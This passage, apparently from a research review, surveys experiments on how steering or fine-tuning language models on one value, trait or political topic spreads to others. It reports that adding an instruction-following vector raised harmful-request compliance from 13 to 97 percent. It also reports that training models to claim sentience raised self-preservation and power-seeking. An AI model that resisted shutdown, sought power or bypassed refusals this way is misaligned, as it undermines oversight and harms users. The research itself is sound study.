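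On a six-point Schwartz questionnaire, the intrinsic vectors raised the score of their target value by 1.74 points on average, and the prompted vectors raised it by 2.21. The researchers then removed from each vector the part that pointed in the same direction as the other. The effect of the intrinsic vectors dropped to 0.47, but that of the prompted vectors dropped only to 1.62.

When the researchers mapped the direction that the two vectors share for each of the ten values, the four broad groups of values fell roughly where Schwartz's circle puts them (an R² of about 0.6 to 0.7, where 1 is a perfect fit). The differences between the vectors pointed in a similar direction for all ten values rather than forming a circle.

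That common direction seems to be a general tendency to follow instructions. The researchers added it to Llama 3.1-8B while a prompt encouraged the model to comply with harmful requests, and the success rate of those requests rose from 13 to 97 percent on one standard test. Prompting for any value, even a good one, may therefore also make the model somewhat more obedient. This increase would be the same for every value, so correcting for shared effects would hide it.

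Han, Lim and colleagues also tested behaviour in text-based games. A vector for power made the model seek power and commit ethical violations more often, while a vector for benevolence reduced both. This suggests the opposition between the two values extends beyond questionnaires and two-option choices, and holds in a chat model. But power and benevolence are only two of the ten values, and their conflict is among the most obvious.

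### Could language alone explain the pattern?

Texts about related values tend to resemble one another, and a model's training data may also include descriptions of Schwartz's theory. Either could produce a circular arrangement of values even if the model has nothing like the motives that the theory describes in people.

Similar wording is the easiest explanation to test, and two studies show that the vectors capture more than particular words. Abootorabi and colleagues had a language model paraphrase every question and both answers, then remade all the vectors. With contrastive activation addition, the match with the circle stayed at 0.46 in Qwen and fell from 0.50 to 0.49 in Llama. With sparse activation steering in Qwen, it fell from 0.51 to 0.44. Han, Lim and colleagues found that vectors made from English text also raised their target values in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean.

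A more serious concern is that many arguments are labelled with several values. The 9,324 arguments in the main collection produced 25,517 items, so the average argument appears under almost three values. If people often label the same argument with both power and achievement, the two vectors will look alike because they come partly from the same text. Abootorabi and colleagues checked this by choosing arguments with a single label where they could. The match for contrastive activation addition then fell from 0.46 to 0.32 in Qwen and from 0.50 to 0.43 in Llama.

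These correlations are still significant, and the match for the unsteered activations also fell, which suggests that the new sample was harder in general. But only about half of the new items had a single label, so a sample without any shared arguments might lower the match further. The check also covered only the vectors, not the behavioural test, where an argument used to make the achievement vector could reappear among the questions about power.

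Paraphrasing can't rule out an explanation based on meaning, because a paraphrase keeps the meaning. In *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025) converted the 57 items of a Schwartz questionnaire into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, without having any person or model answer the items. After the researchers subtracted the average embedding, the similarities between the values explained 55 percent of the variation in the similarities found in human answers. Much of the circle is therefore present in what the items mean.

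The model's knowledge of Schwartz's theory could plausibly explain the results with prompts. The definitions that Han, Choi and colleagues gave GPT-4o closely follow Schwartz's own, so the model could have worked out how someone with those priorities would respond. Earlier models could do some of this. *What does ChatGPT return about human values?* (2023) found that when ChatGPT was given definitions of the values, its text reproduced one of the circle's two dimensions well and the other poorly. This explanation is less convincing for vectors that come from ordinary arguments about policy and religion, because those arguments don't mention the theory.

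Knowledge and meaning also can't be the whole explanation, because the optimised vectors did not produce the pattern in the same models. A model's knowledge of which values belong together seems to affect its choices only when the steering works through the model's own representation of the value. A developer who steers a model toward power in this way should expect it to favour universalism less, even if the only reason is how people write about power.

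## Does training a model in one trait change the traits that go with it in people?

Training a model in one trait usually changes others, but human psychology only weakly predicts which ones. Running the same training on a different model predicts the side effects far better, as does looking at how a model changes after training in other traits.

The main evidence comes from Hunter and colleagues, who raised 24 traits one at a time and measured all the others.

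### How the experiment worked

The 24 traits include some familiar from personality research, such as agreeableness, narcissism and neuroticism, and others that matter mainly for AI systems, such as sycophancy, complying with harmful requests and claiming to be sentient. For each trait, the researchers prepared 50 training questions and at least 100 test questions, each with one answer that showed the trait strongly and one that showed little of it. They also scored these answers on the other traits and replaced questions that brought out several traits at once. Otherwise, a model trained on power-seeking answers might become narcissistic only because those answers were narcissistic too.

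The researchers raised the traits with a system prompt (a written instruction), sample answers in the prompt, fine-tuning on example answers, or reinforcement learning (training by reward). The models were the chat and base versions of Qwen3.5-9B and Nvidia's much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They didn't use every method on every model, so there were ten combinations of method and model, and 240 runs. They excluded 24 runs in which the target trait barely rose. They also used fine-tuning to lower seven of the traits.

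Fine-tuning did not make either chat model noticeably more agreeable or more caring towards users or animals, probably because both already scored high on these traits. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether fine-tuning a chat model to be kind in one way makes it kind in others.

To measure spillover, the researchers had another model rate the answers to each trait's test questions from 0 to 100. They converted the ratings to log-odds, which stretches both ends of the scale, so a rise from 90 to 99 counts almost as much as a rise from 50 to 90 (2.04 against 2.15). They averaged these over the test questions, subtracted the average from before the intervention, and divided by the standard deviation of the scores for that trait. A spillover of 0.5 means the trait rose by half a standard deviation.

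In the median run, the other traits moved 27% as far as the target trait on average, and they moved further when the effect on the target was larger. This ratio ignores direction, so it includes drift and measurement error along with any effect of one trait on another. It is therefore not evidence that the other traits move as they would in people.

### Human correlations as a forecast

In people, narcissism tends to go with a desire for power. If models are similar, training one to be narcissistic should make it more power-seeking and barely affect traits that are unrelated to narcissism in people. Hunter and colleagues used this idea to forecast how fine-tuning a model on one trait would change another, for every pair of traits, and compared it with other ways of predicting this spillover. The table gives the rank correlation between each method's forecasts and the observed spillover.

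| Forecast based on | Correlation with fine-tuning spillover |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt for the same trait in the same model | 0.58 |
| Drift (the average effect of fine-tuning the model on other traits) | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning for the same trait in the same model | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with no theory to follow | About 0.35 |
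| Fine-tuning on answers meant to teach no particular trait | 0.34 |
| Correlations between human traits | 0.32 |
| The model's own prediction | 0.24 |
| Spillover in the opposite direction (from B to A instead of A to B) | 0.18 |

A correlation of 0.32 accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the ranking. The correlation rises to 0.41 for the pairs expected to correlate most strongly in people. Hunter and colleagues point out that the three models' spillover patterns correlate with one another at only 0.69, so human psychology captures roughly half of the signal that could be predicted.

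However, the human correlations did not come from a dataset. Hunter and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5, a model made by Anthropic, recall them. Claude started from a written list of expected correlations, with notes on the research behind them, but the list covered only 27 of the 276 possible pairs. To fill in the rest, Claude rated each trait on six broad factors, such as empathy and rule-following, and calculated:

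predicted spillover = 0.8 × (similarity of the two traits' ratings) × (reliability of trait A) × (reliability of trait B)

Similarity is the cosine between the two sets of ratings, and reliability is lower for traits with no clear human counterpart. Two traits with identical ratings and full reliability would get a prediction of 0.8. If one trait had a reliability of 0.5, the prediction would fall to 0.4.

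Some of the listed evidence isn't about people. For example, the predicted link between self-preservation and power-seeking rests partly on the argument that an AI system with almost any goal has reason to stay switched on and acquire resources. If Claude's picture of human personality is wrong, the forecast could fail even if models closely resemble people. The forecast also did no better than those Claude made without any theory, so the human theory didn't measurably improve Claude's predictions.

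### A comparison with real human data

Feng, Fang and Evans (2026), in *The Illusion of Debiasing*, prompted their models instead of training them. They told three chat models to act as someone high or low in one of six personality traits, then gave them a 100-item questionnaire. For each of the other five traits, they divided its change by the change in the target trait and compared this ratio with the corresponding slope in questionnaire data from 25,914 people in 16 countries and regions.

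When the prompt lowered a trait, the other traits changed in a pattern moderately similar to the human one, with a cosine similarity of about 0.55 in all three models. When the prompt raised a trait, the similarity fell to between −0.29 and about zero. One possible reason is that chat models already score high on some of these traits, so a prompt can raise them only a little, and dividing by a small change magnifies any error. But if the difference is real, it would help explain why human correlations predicted so little in Hunter and colleagues' experiments, which mostly raised traits.

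Steering vectors also give a mixed result. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026) tested a theory that sorts five major personality traits into two groups. Conscientiousness, agreeableness and low neuroticism form one group, and extraversion and openness form the other. The steered models fitted the theory in 46 percent of cases, and no model fitted it for every pair of traits. The test was strict, because a pair counted as a match only if all four correlations between the two traits had the predicted sign.

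Human psychology seems to predict spillover onto harmful traits better than spillover onto others. In Hunter and colleagues' experiment, the correlation between the human forecast and the spillover was between 0.49 and 0.71 for narcissism, power-seeking, claims of superintelligence and compliance with harmful requests, but −0.14 for self-preservation.

Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, also found a close match between models and people for harmful traits. They studied narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, first in 318 people and then in models fine-tuned on psychological questionnaires. Fine-tuning on as few as 36 questionnaire items changed how the models behaved on other tests, including moral dilemmas, and the changes resembled the profiles of people with these traits. But questionnaires of this kind ask directly about manipulation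 and callousness, so callous answers to moral dilemmas are very similar to what the models were trained on.

### Changes that follow almost any training

A forecast based on drift doesn't account for which trait the researchers trained. For example, to predict how training a model in narcissism will affect its honesty, it uses the average effect on honesty of training in all the other traits. Even so, drift correlates with fine-tuning spillover at 0.58, well above the 0.32 for human psychology.

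The table shows the drift in three traits of the chat version of Qwen3.5-9B. For comparison, it also shows the effect of fine-tuning the model on answers not meant to teach any trait.

| Trait | Average effect of training in other traits | Effect of training in no particular trait |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be sentient | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Complying with harmful requests | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Caring about the user | −0.99 | −0.34 |

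Hunter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning undoes some of the training that turned the base model into a chat model. If so, the traits on which the two versions differ most should drift most. Across the 24 traits, drift correlates at 0.88 with the difference between the base and chat models. Part of this correlation could arise because extreme scores tend to move towards the middle after any change, but it is still 0.72 after correcting for each trait's starting score.

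The effects in the middle column are about three to five times those in the last, so most of the drift doesn't come from fine-tuning itself. Perhaps example answers that show a strong trait differ more from a chat model's usual answers than neutral ones do, so training on them moves the model further from its usual character.

Drift makes the human forecast harder to interpret. Hunter and colleagues don't report whether human correlations still predict anything after drift is subtracted, which is what the baseline test requires. The forecast is better than chance, but we therefore don't know whether it captures links between particular traits.

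### Cooperation and claims of sentience

Some side effects were the opposite of what human psychology predicts. The table shows the effects of fine-tuning in standard deviations, averaged over the three models.

| Trait raised by training | Trait measured | Human forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | Complying with harmful requests | Falls | 0.84 |
| Cooperation | Punitiveness | Falls | 0.62 |
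| Cooperation | Agreeableness | Rises | −0.52 |
| Cooperation | Caring about the user | Rises | −0.52 |
| Certainty | Agreeableness | About 0 | −2.2 |
| Honesty and humility | Narcissism | −0.60 | −0.59 |
| Narcissism | Honesty and humility | −0.60 | −0.08 |
| Power-seeking | Honesty and humility | −0.74 | −0.04 |

Across all the traits measured after cooperation training, the forecast based on how traits go together in people correlated at −0.44 with the actual changes, so a developer would have made better predictions by reversing it.

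Drift probably explains part of this. In the chat version of Qwen3.5-9B, training in a trait raises compliance with harmful requests by 0.56 on average and lowers caring about the user by 0.99. If the other two models drifted as much, about two thirds of the 0.84 rise in compliance would come from drift rather than from training in cooperation. The rest may arise because a model that has learned to go along with others also goes along with a user who wants to hurt someone. That would not explain why punitiveness also rose.

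Teaching models to claim that they are sentient raised self-preservation by 1.10, the largest rise in a harmful trait after harmless-looking training. The models often became more power-seeking too. Human psychology offers little guidance here, because people don't differ in whether they claim to be sentient. Claude treated the claim as a form of boasting, similar to claiming superintelligence. The result also fits the idea that training brings out a whole character, here the self-aware machine of science fiction that resists being switched off.

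Other harmless-looking traits had similar effects. Training in rule-based ethics raised self-preservation by 0.57, and training in virtue ethics, which judges actions by the character they express, raised spitefulness by 0.56. Greater appetite for risk went with more compliance with harmful requests (0.65). All three models showed these increases. However, Hunter and colleagues trained each model only once per trait and method, and selected these effects because they were the largest of many. Repeating the experiment would probably produce somewhat smaller effects.

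### When A changes B but B does not change A

Training the models to be honest and humble made them less narcissistic, by almost exactly the predicted amount, but training them to be narcissistic left their honesty and humility nearly unchanged. Similarly, training them to be spiteful raised compliance with harmful requests by 1.2 and power-seeking by 0.43, but training them to seek power raised spitefulness by only 0.12, and training them to be narcissistic did not raise it.

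A correlation between traits in people cannot predict this asymmetry, because the correlation between narcissism and honesty is the same in both directions. But spillover between crime and terrorism in Hopkins and Mummolo's experiment also ran mostly one way, so asymmetry doesn't make models unlike people. The problem is that a correlation measures static constraint, or how well one trait predicts another, whereas training tests something closer to dynamic constraint, or how much changing one trait changes another.

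If the effects between traits were symmetric, developers could train a model to seek power, see which ordinary traits changed, and then avoid training those traits in the same direction. This would work badly for fine-tuning, where the effect of training trait B on trait A predicts the reverse effect at only 0.18. For reinforcement learning, the figure is 0.56. The researchers excluded cases where a trait near the end of its scale had barely changed, so neither figure is simply a result of traits having no room to move.

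Drift could explain some of the difference. If fine-tuning in any trait makes a model less caring toward users, then training in certainty will reduce caring even if training in caring doesn't reduce certainty. Drift is not among the three best predictors of spillover from reinforcement learning, so the links between traits could be more symmetrical there. Reinforcement learning also uses the model's own answers, so it doesn't teach another writer's style.

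### Three clusters of traits

Hunter and colleagues also looked for groups of traits that tend to change together. They used factor analysis, the technique behind most theories of human personality, with each modified version of a model in place of a person. They first subtracted the average effect of each method, which removes much of the drift, and left out five traits that concern reasoning style, taste or safety. Three groups explain about half of the variation in the remaining 19 traits.

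| Cluster | Traits that rise together | Traits that fall as those rise |
|---|---|---|
| Grandiosity | Narcissism, claiming superintelligence, risk-taking, power-seeking, sycophancy, claiming sentience, acquiring resources | None |
| Kindness | Agreeableness, caring about the user, caring about animals, virtue ethics | Punitiveness, spitefulness, neuroticism |
| Principle | Honesty and humility, cooperation, rule-based ethics | None |

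The names are only labels for the traits in each cluster. All three clusters appeared in all three models, with a similarity of at least 0.92, where 1 is identical and shuffled data rarely exceed 0.58. Self-preservation did not clearly belong to any cluster.

Each cluster makes some sense in human terms, but the division between them is less familiar. According to Lulla and colleagues, narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism in people share a core of low agreeableness and low honesty and humility. In the models, narcissism, kindness and honesty belong to separate clusters, so a model can become more grandiose without becoming much less honest. If the models had the same structure as people, the three traits would form a single cluster, with narcissism opposite the other two.

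The opposition between kindness and spite also seems to be weaker inside the model than in its behaviour. In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 24 traits and recorded how each run shifted the model's activations. All 24 shifts pointed in broadly similar directions, and a shared component made up about half of each. Without that component, the shifts for traits with opposite effects on behaviour were no more opposed than those for randomly chosen pairs. The difference-based steering vectors that Abootorabi and colleagues tested, by contrast, partly followed the Schwartz circle. Such a vector is made by contrasting two answers, which isolates a value from everything the answers share, whereas fine-tuning also teaches the model whatever else the example answers have in common.

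### Does spillover come from the model or from the training data?

The best predictor of spillover between traits is the spillover in other models fine-tuned on the same answers. This may be because the models link traits in similar ways, or because the answers teach several traits at once. Hunter and colleagues removed the most obvious overlaps between traits, but their example answers, mostly written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, still had a distinctive style.

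A side experiment shows that the style of the training text can affect a model's traits. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1-8B on ordinary answers from three other models, without asking for any particular trait. In two of the three cases, Llama's traits shifted towards those of the model that had produced the answers. The correlation was 0.90 for Qwen3-8B and 0.71 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, but 0.38 for Nemotron, which was no better than chance.

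Training data from people can carry human trait correlations into a model. *BIG5-CHAT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) started with 846,304 Facebook posts by people who had taken a personality test. It used models trained on these posts to help write 100,000 short dialogues, each expressing a high or low level of one trait. Llama 3 models fine-tuned on the dialogues showed trait correlations closer to those in human questionnaires than the same models did when a prompt described the trait. But people who score high on one trait tend to differ on others too, and their posts presumably reflect all of them. The models could therefore have learned the human pattern from data derived from these posts, even if they did not link the traits that way before fine-tuning.

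The side effects also depend on the method used to change a trait. The largest Llama 3 model that Li and colleagues tested scored 59.8 on mathematics before any change. Fine-tuning it on highly neurotic dialogues left the score at 59.4, while prompting it to be highly neurotic cut the score to 29.1. Training it toward the same trait on pairs of preferred and rejected dialogues cut the score to 22.1.

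In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote real chatbot answers to be warmer while trying to keep their content the same, then fine-tuned five models on them. The warm models gave wrong answers to factual and medical questions 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad. To separate the effect of warmth from that of fine-tuning, the researchers also trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same answers. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals', so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the loss of accuracy. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals did.

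Whether this matches human psychology depends on which human evidence we use, because different evidence supports opposite predictions for the same pair of traits. Ibrahim and colleagues expected the result because people often soften the truth or tell white lies to protect a relationship. Research on personality traits suggests the opposite, since people low in agreeableness also tend to be low in honesty and humility. The list given to Claude links caring about the user with sycophancy because caring people avoid conflict, but it also links flattery with manipulative people. In Hunter and colleagues' analysis, sycophancy belongs with narcissism and power-seeking, not with kindness.

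### Traits that change into their neighbours

A model can also pick up a trait from seemingly unrelated data. In subliminal learning, researchers tell a "teacher" model to have some preference, such as a love of emerald, then have it write unrelated text, like lists of random numbers. They fine-tune a "student" copy of the same model on the text, and the student often acquires the preference. Because people can't see the preference in the numbers, this method removes the obvious cues of content and tone that complicate other training experiments.

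Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, tested whether the student acquires the teacher's exact preference or a related one. They used 30 favourite colours, 30 cities and 30 animals, and measured the change in each student's probability of naming every option. A teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald. Across five models and several kinds of text, some other option gained more than the teacher's favourite in 678 of 900 cases. In 508 of those 678, an option from the same group as the favourite, such as another shade of the same colour, gained more than the favourite.

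This may be partly because some answers are easier to raise than others. But after Zhao and Zhong made the same kind of correction as Abootorabi and colleagues, options from the same group still gained more than options from other groups in all 30 versions of the experiment. These preferences therefore spread to related ones by more than any common shift would explain. The experiment covered only preferences for colours, cities and animals, so it doesn't show that values or character traits spread in the same way.

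The spread seems to depend on how the model represents the preferences. Teachers with similar preferences favoured similar numbers, so their lists carried overlapping signals. The researchers also recorded how the instruction to love a colour changed the teacher's activations, then added the same change to an untrained student. Its effects on the student's answers correlated with those of subliminal learning, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.81 depending on the kind of preference and text.

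A preference can even turn almost entirely into a neighbouring one. When the teacher model preferred vermilion, the student's preferences for vermilion, scarlet, crimson and red rose by similar amounts in the first 50 steps of training. After that, red and scarlet pulled ahead. By the end, the probability of answering "red" had risen about 54,000-fold and "scarlet" about 500-fold. The probability of "vermilion" had risen by less than a fifth, so a test for vermilion alone would have found almost no effect.

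The earliest changes were much the same for every teacher. Before training, the student nearly always named blue as its favourite colour. After 43 of 471 steps, blue had become less likely with 29 of the 30 teachers, including those whose favourite had nothing to do with blue, and most other colours had become more likely. Differences between the teachers emerged only later. Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned the Qwen models for only about seven steps of eight examples each. Steps in the two experiments aren't directly comparable, but longer training might have produced less drift relative to each trait's own effects.

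## Does training a model on one political topic change its views on others?

Training a model on one political topic usually changes its answers on others. When the training favours the left or the right, the other answers mostly move in the same direction. Models also shift after training on balanced or unpolitical text, so ideology doesn't explain part of the movement. In people, by contrast, the opinion articles Coppock and Green tested barely changed readers' views on other issues.

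### Training on one side of one topic

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, used GPT-4 to write roughly 1,000 questions on each of six topics: crime and guns, the economy, gender, immigration, race, and science. Each question had a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 on one side's answers for a single topic, after removing questions that touched on any of the other five. GPT-4 then rated the models' new answers as left (−1), neutral (0) or right (1), so the largest possible shift is 2 points.

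GPT-3.5 and Llama both moved in the trained direction on most topics. GPT-3.5 became strongly right-leaning on science after training on right-leaning answers about race, and some rightward shifts came close to the maximum. In Llama, 100 one-sided answers about gender were enough to shift its answers on the economy and race.

The test prompt probably made these shifts larger. It asked for an answer that reflects "a distinct political ideology", although it allowed a neutral one. A model just trained to write right-leaning answers will naturally take that side when asked to pick one. The result shows which side the model takes on request, and it may answer an ordinary user differently.

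### General and topic-specific neurons

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, used the same questions to look for the cause inside four small models. They studied neurons, the units in a layer that each produce one activation. For each topic, they trained a left and a right version of a model, ran both on the same text, and scored every neuron by how much its activation differed:

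score = √(average of (activation in the right version − activation in the left version)²)

For each topic, they selected the 5 percent of neurons with the highest scores. Neurons selected for all six topics count as general political neurons, and the rest of each topic's selection counts as specific to that topic.

About 4.35 percent of all neurons were general and about 0.65 percent were topic-specific, so almost nine in ten of the neurons that differed most on any one topic were the same for all six. These shared neurons aren't necessarily political, because a neuron whose activation varies widely could score highly after any kind of training.

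To test what the neurons do, Zhang and colleagues replaced the chosen neurons' activations with those from a right-trained version while the original model wrote its answers. Replacing the general neurons' activations moved answers to the right across the topics, while replacing those of topic-specific neurons mainly moved answers on their own topic. Both results held in all four models, so the general neurons do spread much of the change from one topic to the others.

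If so, freezing the general neurons during training should limit the spread. The researchers froze these neurons' weights, then trained each model on right-leaning answers as before. The table averages the results over the six training topics. Spread is the typical size of the shift, in either direction, on the five untrained topics. Answers are scored from −1 to 1.

| Model | Spread after ordinary training | With general neurons frozen | With random neurons frozen | Reduction from freezing general neurons |
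|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 33% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 38% |

Zhang and colleagues report an average reduction of 20 percent. In three of the models, that figure matches the drop of about 0.20 points, but the proportional reduction is larger. The researchers also report that the models still learned the intended stance on the training topic.

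However, well over half of the spread remained, and freezing more neurons did not remove it. When the researchers raised the selection from 5 to 25 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, they froze all the earlier general neurons and many more, but the spread rose from 0.42 to 0.58. Training can apparently produce much the same change through other neurons.

### From economics and music to guns

The strongest evidence that the spread follows ideology comes from Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*. They fine-tuned three versions of GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions, with answers in dry academic prose that mentioned no parties or politicians. The first version's training answers stressed the efficiency of markets, the second's stressed market failures and inequality, and the third's were balanced. A judge model then rated each version's answers on other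 topics from 0 (right) to 1 (left).

On new economics questions, the right-trained version moved by −0.26 and the left-trained one by 0.24. Across other topics, such as criminal justice, health and education, they moved by an average of −0.186 and 0.168, respectively. The spillover was about 70 percent of the target effect, compared with an average of about −2 percent in Coppock and Green's experiments. Answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed.

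Putting five of the training examples in the original model's prompt had a less consistent effect. Left-leaning examples moved its answers on economics by 0.17 and on other topics by about 0.15. Right-leaning examples moved economics by −0.21 but other topics by only about −0.01, even though the prompt included an instruction to keep the same values on every topic. GPT-4.1 already leans left, which may be why a few right-leaning examples changed so little beyond economics.

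The researchers also trained versions on musical taste. The right-coded answers expressed a preference for country music, and the left-coded ones for pop, indie and hip-hop. To check the results without a judge model, the researchers used two sets of questions written by people. One was a collection of Pew opinion surveys, where a positive score means the model's answers are closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans'. The other was the Political Compass, a 62-item questionnaire that places the respondent on an economic scale (negative is left) and a social scale (negative is libertarian, positive is authoritarian).

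| GPT-4.1 trained on | Closeness to Democrats | Economic score | Social score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.047 | −8.38 | −8.10 |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.072 | −10.00 | −9.49 |
| Balanced economics | 0.034 | −3.50 | −5.74 |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.008 | −4.00 | −6.62 |
| Left-coded music | 0.076 | −9.63 | −8.82 |
| Right-coded music | −0.058 | 3.38 | 6.10 |

The left and right versions differ in the expected direction on every measure, and the gap is largest for music. We wouldn't expect a person who came to prefer country music to change their mind about gun control. The model seems to generalize from a taste that is more common among conservatives to conservative answers on everything else.

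The balanced version moved as far right on the Political Compass as the version trained on right-leaning economics. It also scored the same (0.28, up from 0.09) on prompts designed to draw out extreme right-wing views. This makes it harder to attribute the right-leaning version's shift to the slant of its training text. Graham and colleagues suggest that even balanced economics is to the right of a model that starts on the left. Another possibility is that training on dry prose pulls a left-leaning model towards the centre, whatever the subject.

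A smaller experiment with Google's Gemma-3 12B supports the second explanation. Training on right-leaning economics moved the model by −0.039, but training on balanced economics moved it by −0.060, and training on scientific answers about food safety moved it by −0.032. Left-leaning economics moved it by 0.087, which this drift can't explain.

The effect also appears when the training text wasn't written by a model. Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on questions and answers from think tank websites, probably the closest match to Coppock and Green's opinion articles. Material from right-leaning organisations moved the model's views on the other topics by −0.07, and material from left-leaning ones moved them by 0.11. Some of the left-leaning material covered subjects that were also in the test, so the second figure includes some direct effects.

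Mixing an equal number of ordinary assistant answers into the training data weakened the spread to other topics. The left-trained version kept about half of its shift and still differed from the original in all ten categories of political and social questions, while the right-trained version differed in only two.

### Sports teams

The sports teams a model was trained to prefer did not reliably predict its politics. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained two versions of Qwen2.5-32B to answer the question "What's your favorite sports team?" One was trained on 98 answers naming teams from coastal states, and the other on 99 naming teams from the American South. Terry expected the coastal version to become more liberal and the Southern one more conservative. To test this, Terry had the models give ratings from 0 to 9 on nine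 questions, chosen in advance, about subjects such as abortion, immigration and the two main parties.

The ratings changed, sometimes drastically. The original model almost always rated its support for gay marriage at 9, but both new versions occasionally rated theirs at 1. Both often rated their support for ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, at 0 instead of 5. But the two versions mostly gave similar ratings, and neither moved clearly to the left or right. Both became more supportive of gun rights, a conservative position, and of abortion, a liberal one.

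Terry suggests that the models may mainly have learned to state opinions. The original model tends to say that, as an AI, it has no personal opinions, whereas every training example names a favourite without hesitation. This could explain why the rating for ICE fell from a cautious 5 to 0. It doesn't explain the low ratings for gay marriage, since the original model already gave it a 9.

Terry's other suggestion, that training made the models less coherent, fits those ratings better. The original model put more than 95 percent of its probability on a single rating for eight of the nine questions, while the new versions spread theirs more widely. When Terry asked the Southern version to explain a rating of 1 for gay marriage, it sometimes defended it, sometimes said it should have been a 9, and sometimes called marriage equality a basic human right. Training another version on favourite colours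 would help show whether sports had anything to do with these changes.

Training on music may have worked where training on sports failed because the music answers conveyed values as well as tastes. For example, the right-coded answer to a question about what to play for children recommended Johnny Cash, real instruments and lyrics "that aren't filthy", which expresses a view about decency. Naming a team doesn't express a view like that. The two experiments also used different models and training settings, so this comparison is only suggestive.

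### Learning to match a population

Some researchers train models to predict how a population answers a survey. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a small Llama model on American survey data. On one question, 54 percent of people called education spending a top federal priority, 34 percent called it important but not a top priority, and the rest gave it a lower priority or opposed it. The model learned to give each answer a probability equal to the share of people who chose it.

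Jo trained a separate version of the model on each of eight topics, including religion, politics and COVID-19, and tested it on the other seven. Jo measured the distance between the model's probabilities and people's answers by how much probability would have to move, and how far along the scale, to make the two match. In all but one of the topic pairs, training on one topic brought the model closer to people's answers on the other. Some of the largest gains were on trust in institutions, after training on COVID-19 or on politics.

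This apparent spillover may only mean that the model became less certain. An untrained model often puts too much probability on one answer, and learning to spread it out would improve the match on any topic. In a related experiment with all topics mixed together, Jo flattened the original model's probabilities by a fixed amount, without changing which answers it favoured. This reduced the average distance from 0.22 to 0.17, while full training reduced it to 0.13 on new questions. Flattening alone therefore produced more than half of the gain, without the model learning anything about people's opinions.

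The rest of the gain may not be a change of view either. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) trained models to predict the answers of a group named in the prompt, such as people who live in the South. Training reduced the prediction error by 32 to 46 percent compared with the best alternative methods, and the improvement extended to new topics and to groups absent from the training data. A model that learns to give the typical answers of many groups has become better at imitation, without adopting any one group's opinions.

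Training a model to imitate people's opinions on one topic can also improve its imitation more on related topics than on others. Chuang, Nirunwiroj and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Demographics*, used a survey of 564 Americans in which opinions on 64 statements formed nine clusters. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to predict people's answers to one statement, then tested it on others. For beliefs about the supernatural, the average error on a six-point scale fell from 2.58 to 1.29 after training on a statement from the same cluster, but only to 2.31 after training on one from another cluster. For partisan issues, it fell from 1.41 to 1.25 with same-cluster training and to 1.35 with training on another cluster. The model did learn which beliefs go together in people, but on partisan issues same-cluster training helped only slightly more.

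### General and ideological spread

To separate the two kinds of spread, researchers need a left-trained and a right-trained version of the same model, with training texts that differ only in their politics. Whatever the two have in common is general spread, and whatever separates them is ideological:

general spread = (shift after left training + shift after right training) ÷ 2

ideological spread = (shift after left training − shift after right training) ÷ 2

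For GPT-4.1 trained on economics, the general part is (0.168 − 0.186) ÷ 2 = −0.009 and the ideological part is (0.168 + 0.186) ÷ 2 = 0.177. For Gemma, they are 0.024 and 0.063. In Terry's experiment, the two versions changed in similar ways, so nearly all of the spread was general. The survey experiments have no left and right versions to compare. The figures for frozen neurons combine both kinds of spread because they cover only right-leaning training and ignore the direction of each shift.

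A model's internal representation of partisanship could also explain how training on one political topic affects its views on others. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a single direction in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B that separates Republican from Democratic text. The direction correctly ranks a pair of tweets, one from each party, 94.5 percent of the time, and strengthening or removing it while the model writes shifts the output. Training that moves a model along such a direction would affect many topics at once.

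The spread would then depend more on how partisan a topic is than on how closely it relates to the training topic. The Pew survey results partly fit this. The versions of GPT-4.1 trained on left- and right-leaning economics differed by 0.24 on a 2020 survey about guns, but by only 0.14 on economic inequality, the subject closest to their training. They hardly differed on automation or trust in science. But they didn't differ on race either, even though it divides the parties sharply, so a single partisan direction can't fully explain the results.

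## How far does training in one kind of bad behaviour spread?

Emergent misalignment can appear in situations unrelated to the training examples. How far it spreads depends heavily on the model, the purpose that the training examples imply, and how closely a new question resembles those examples. Most kinds of bad behaviour increase together.

### Insecure code

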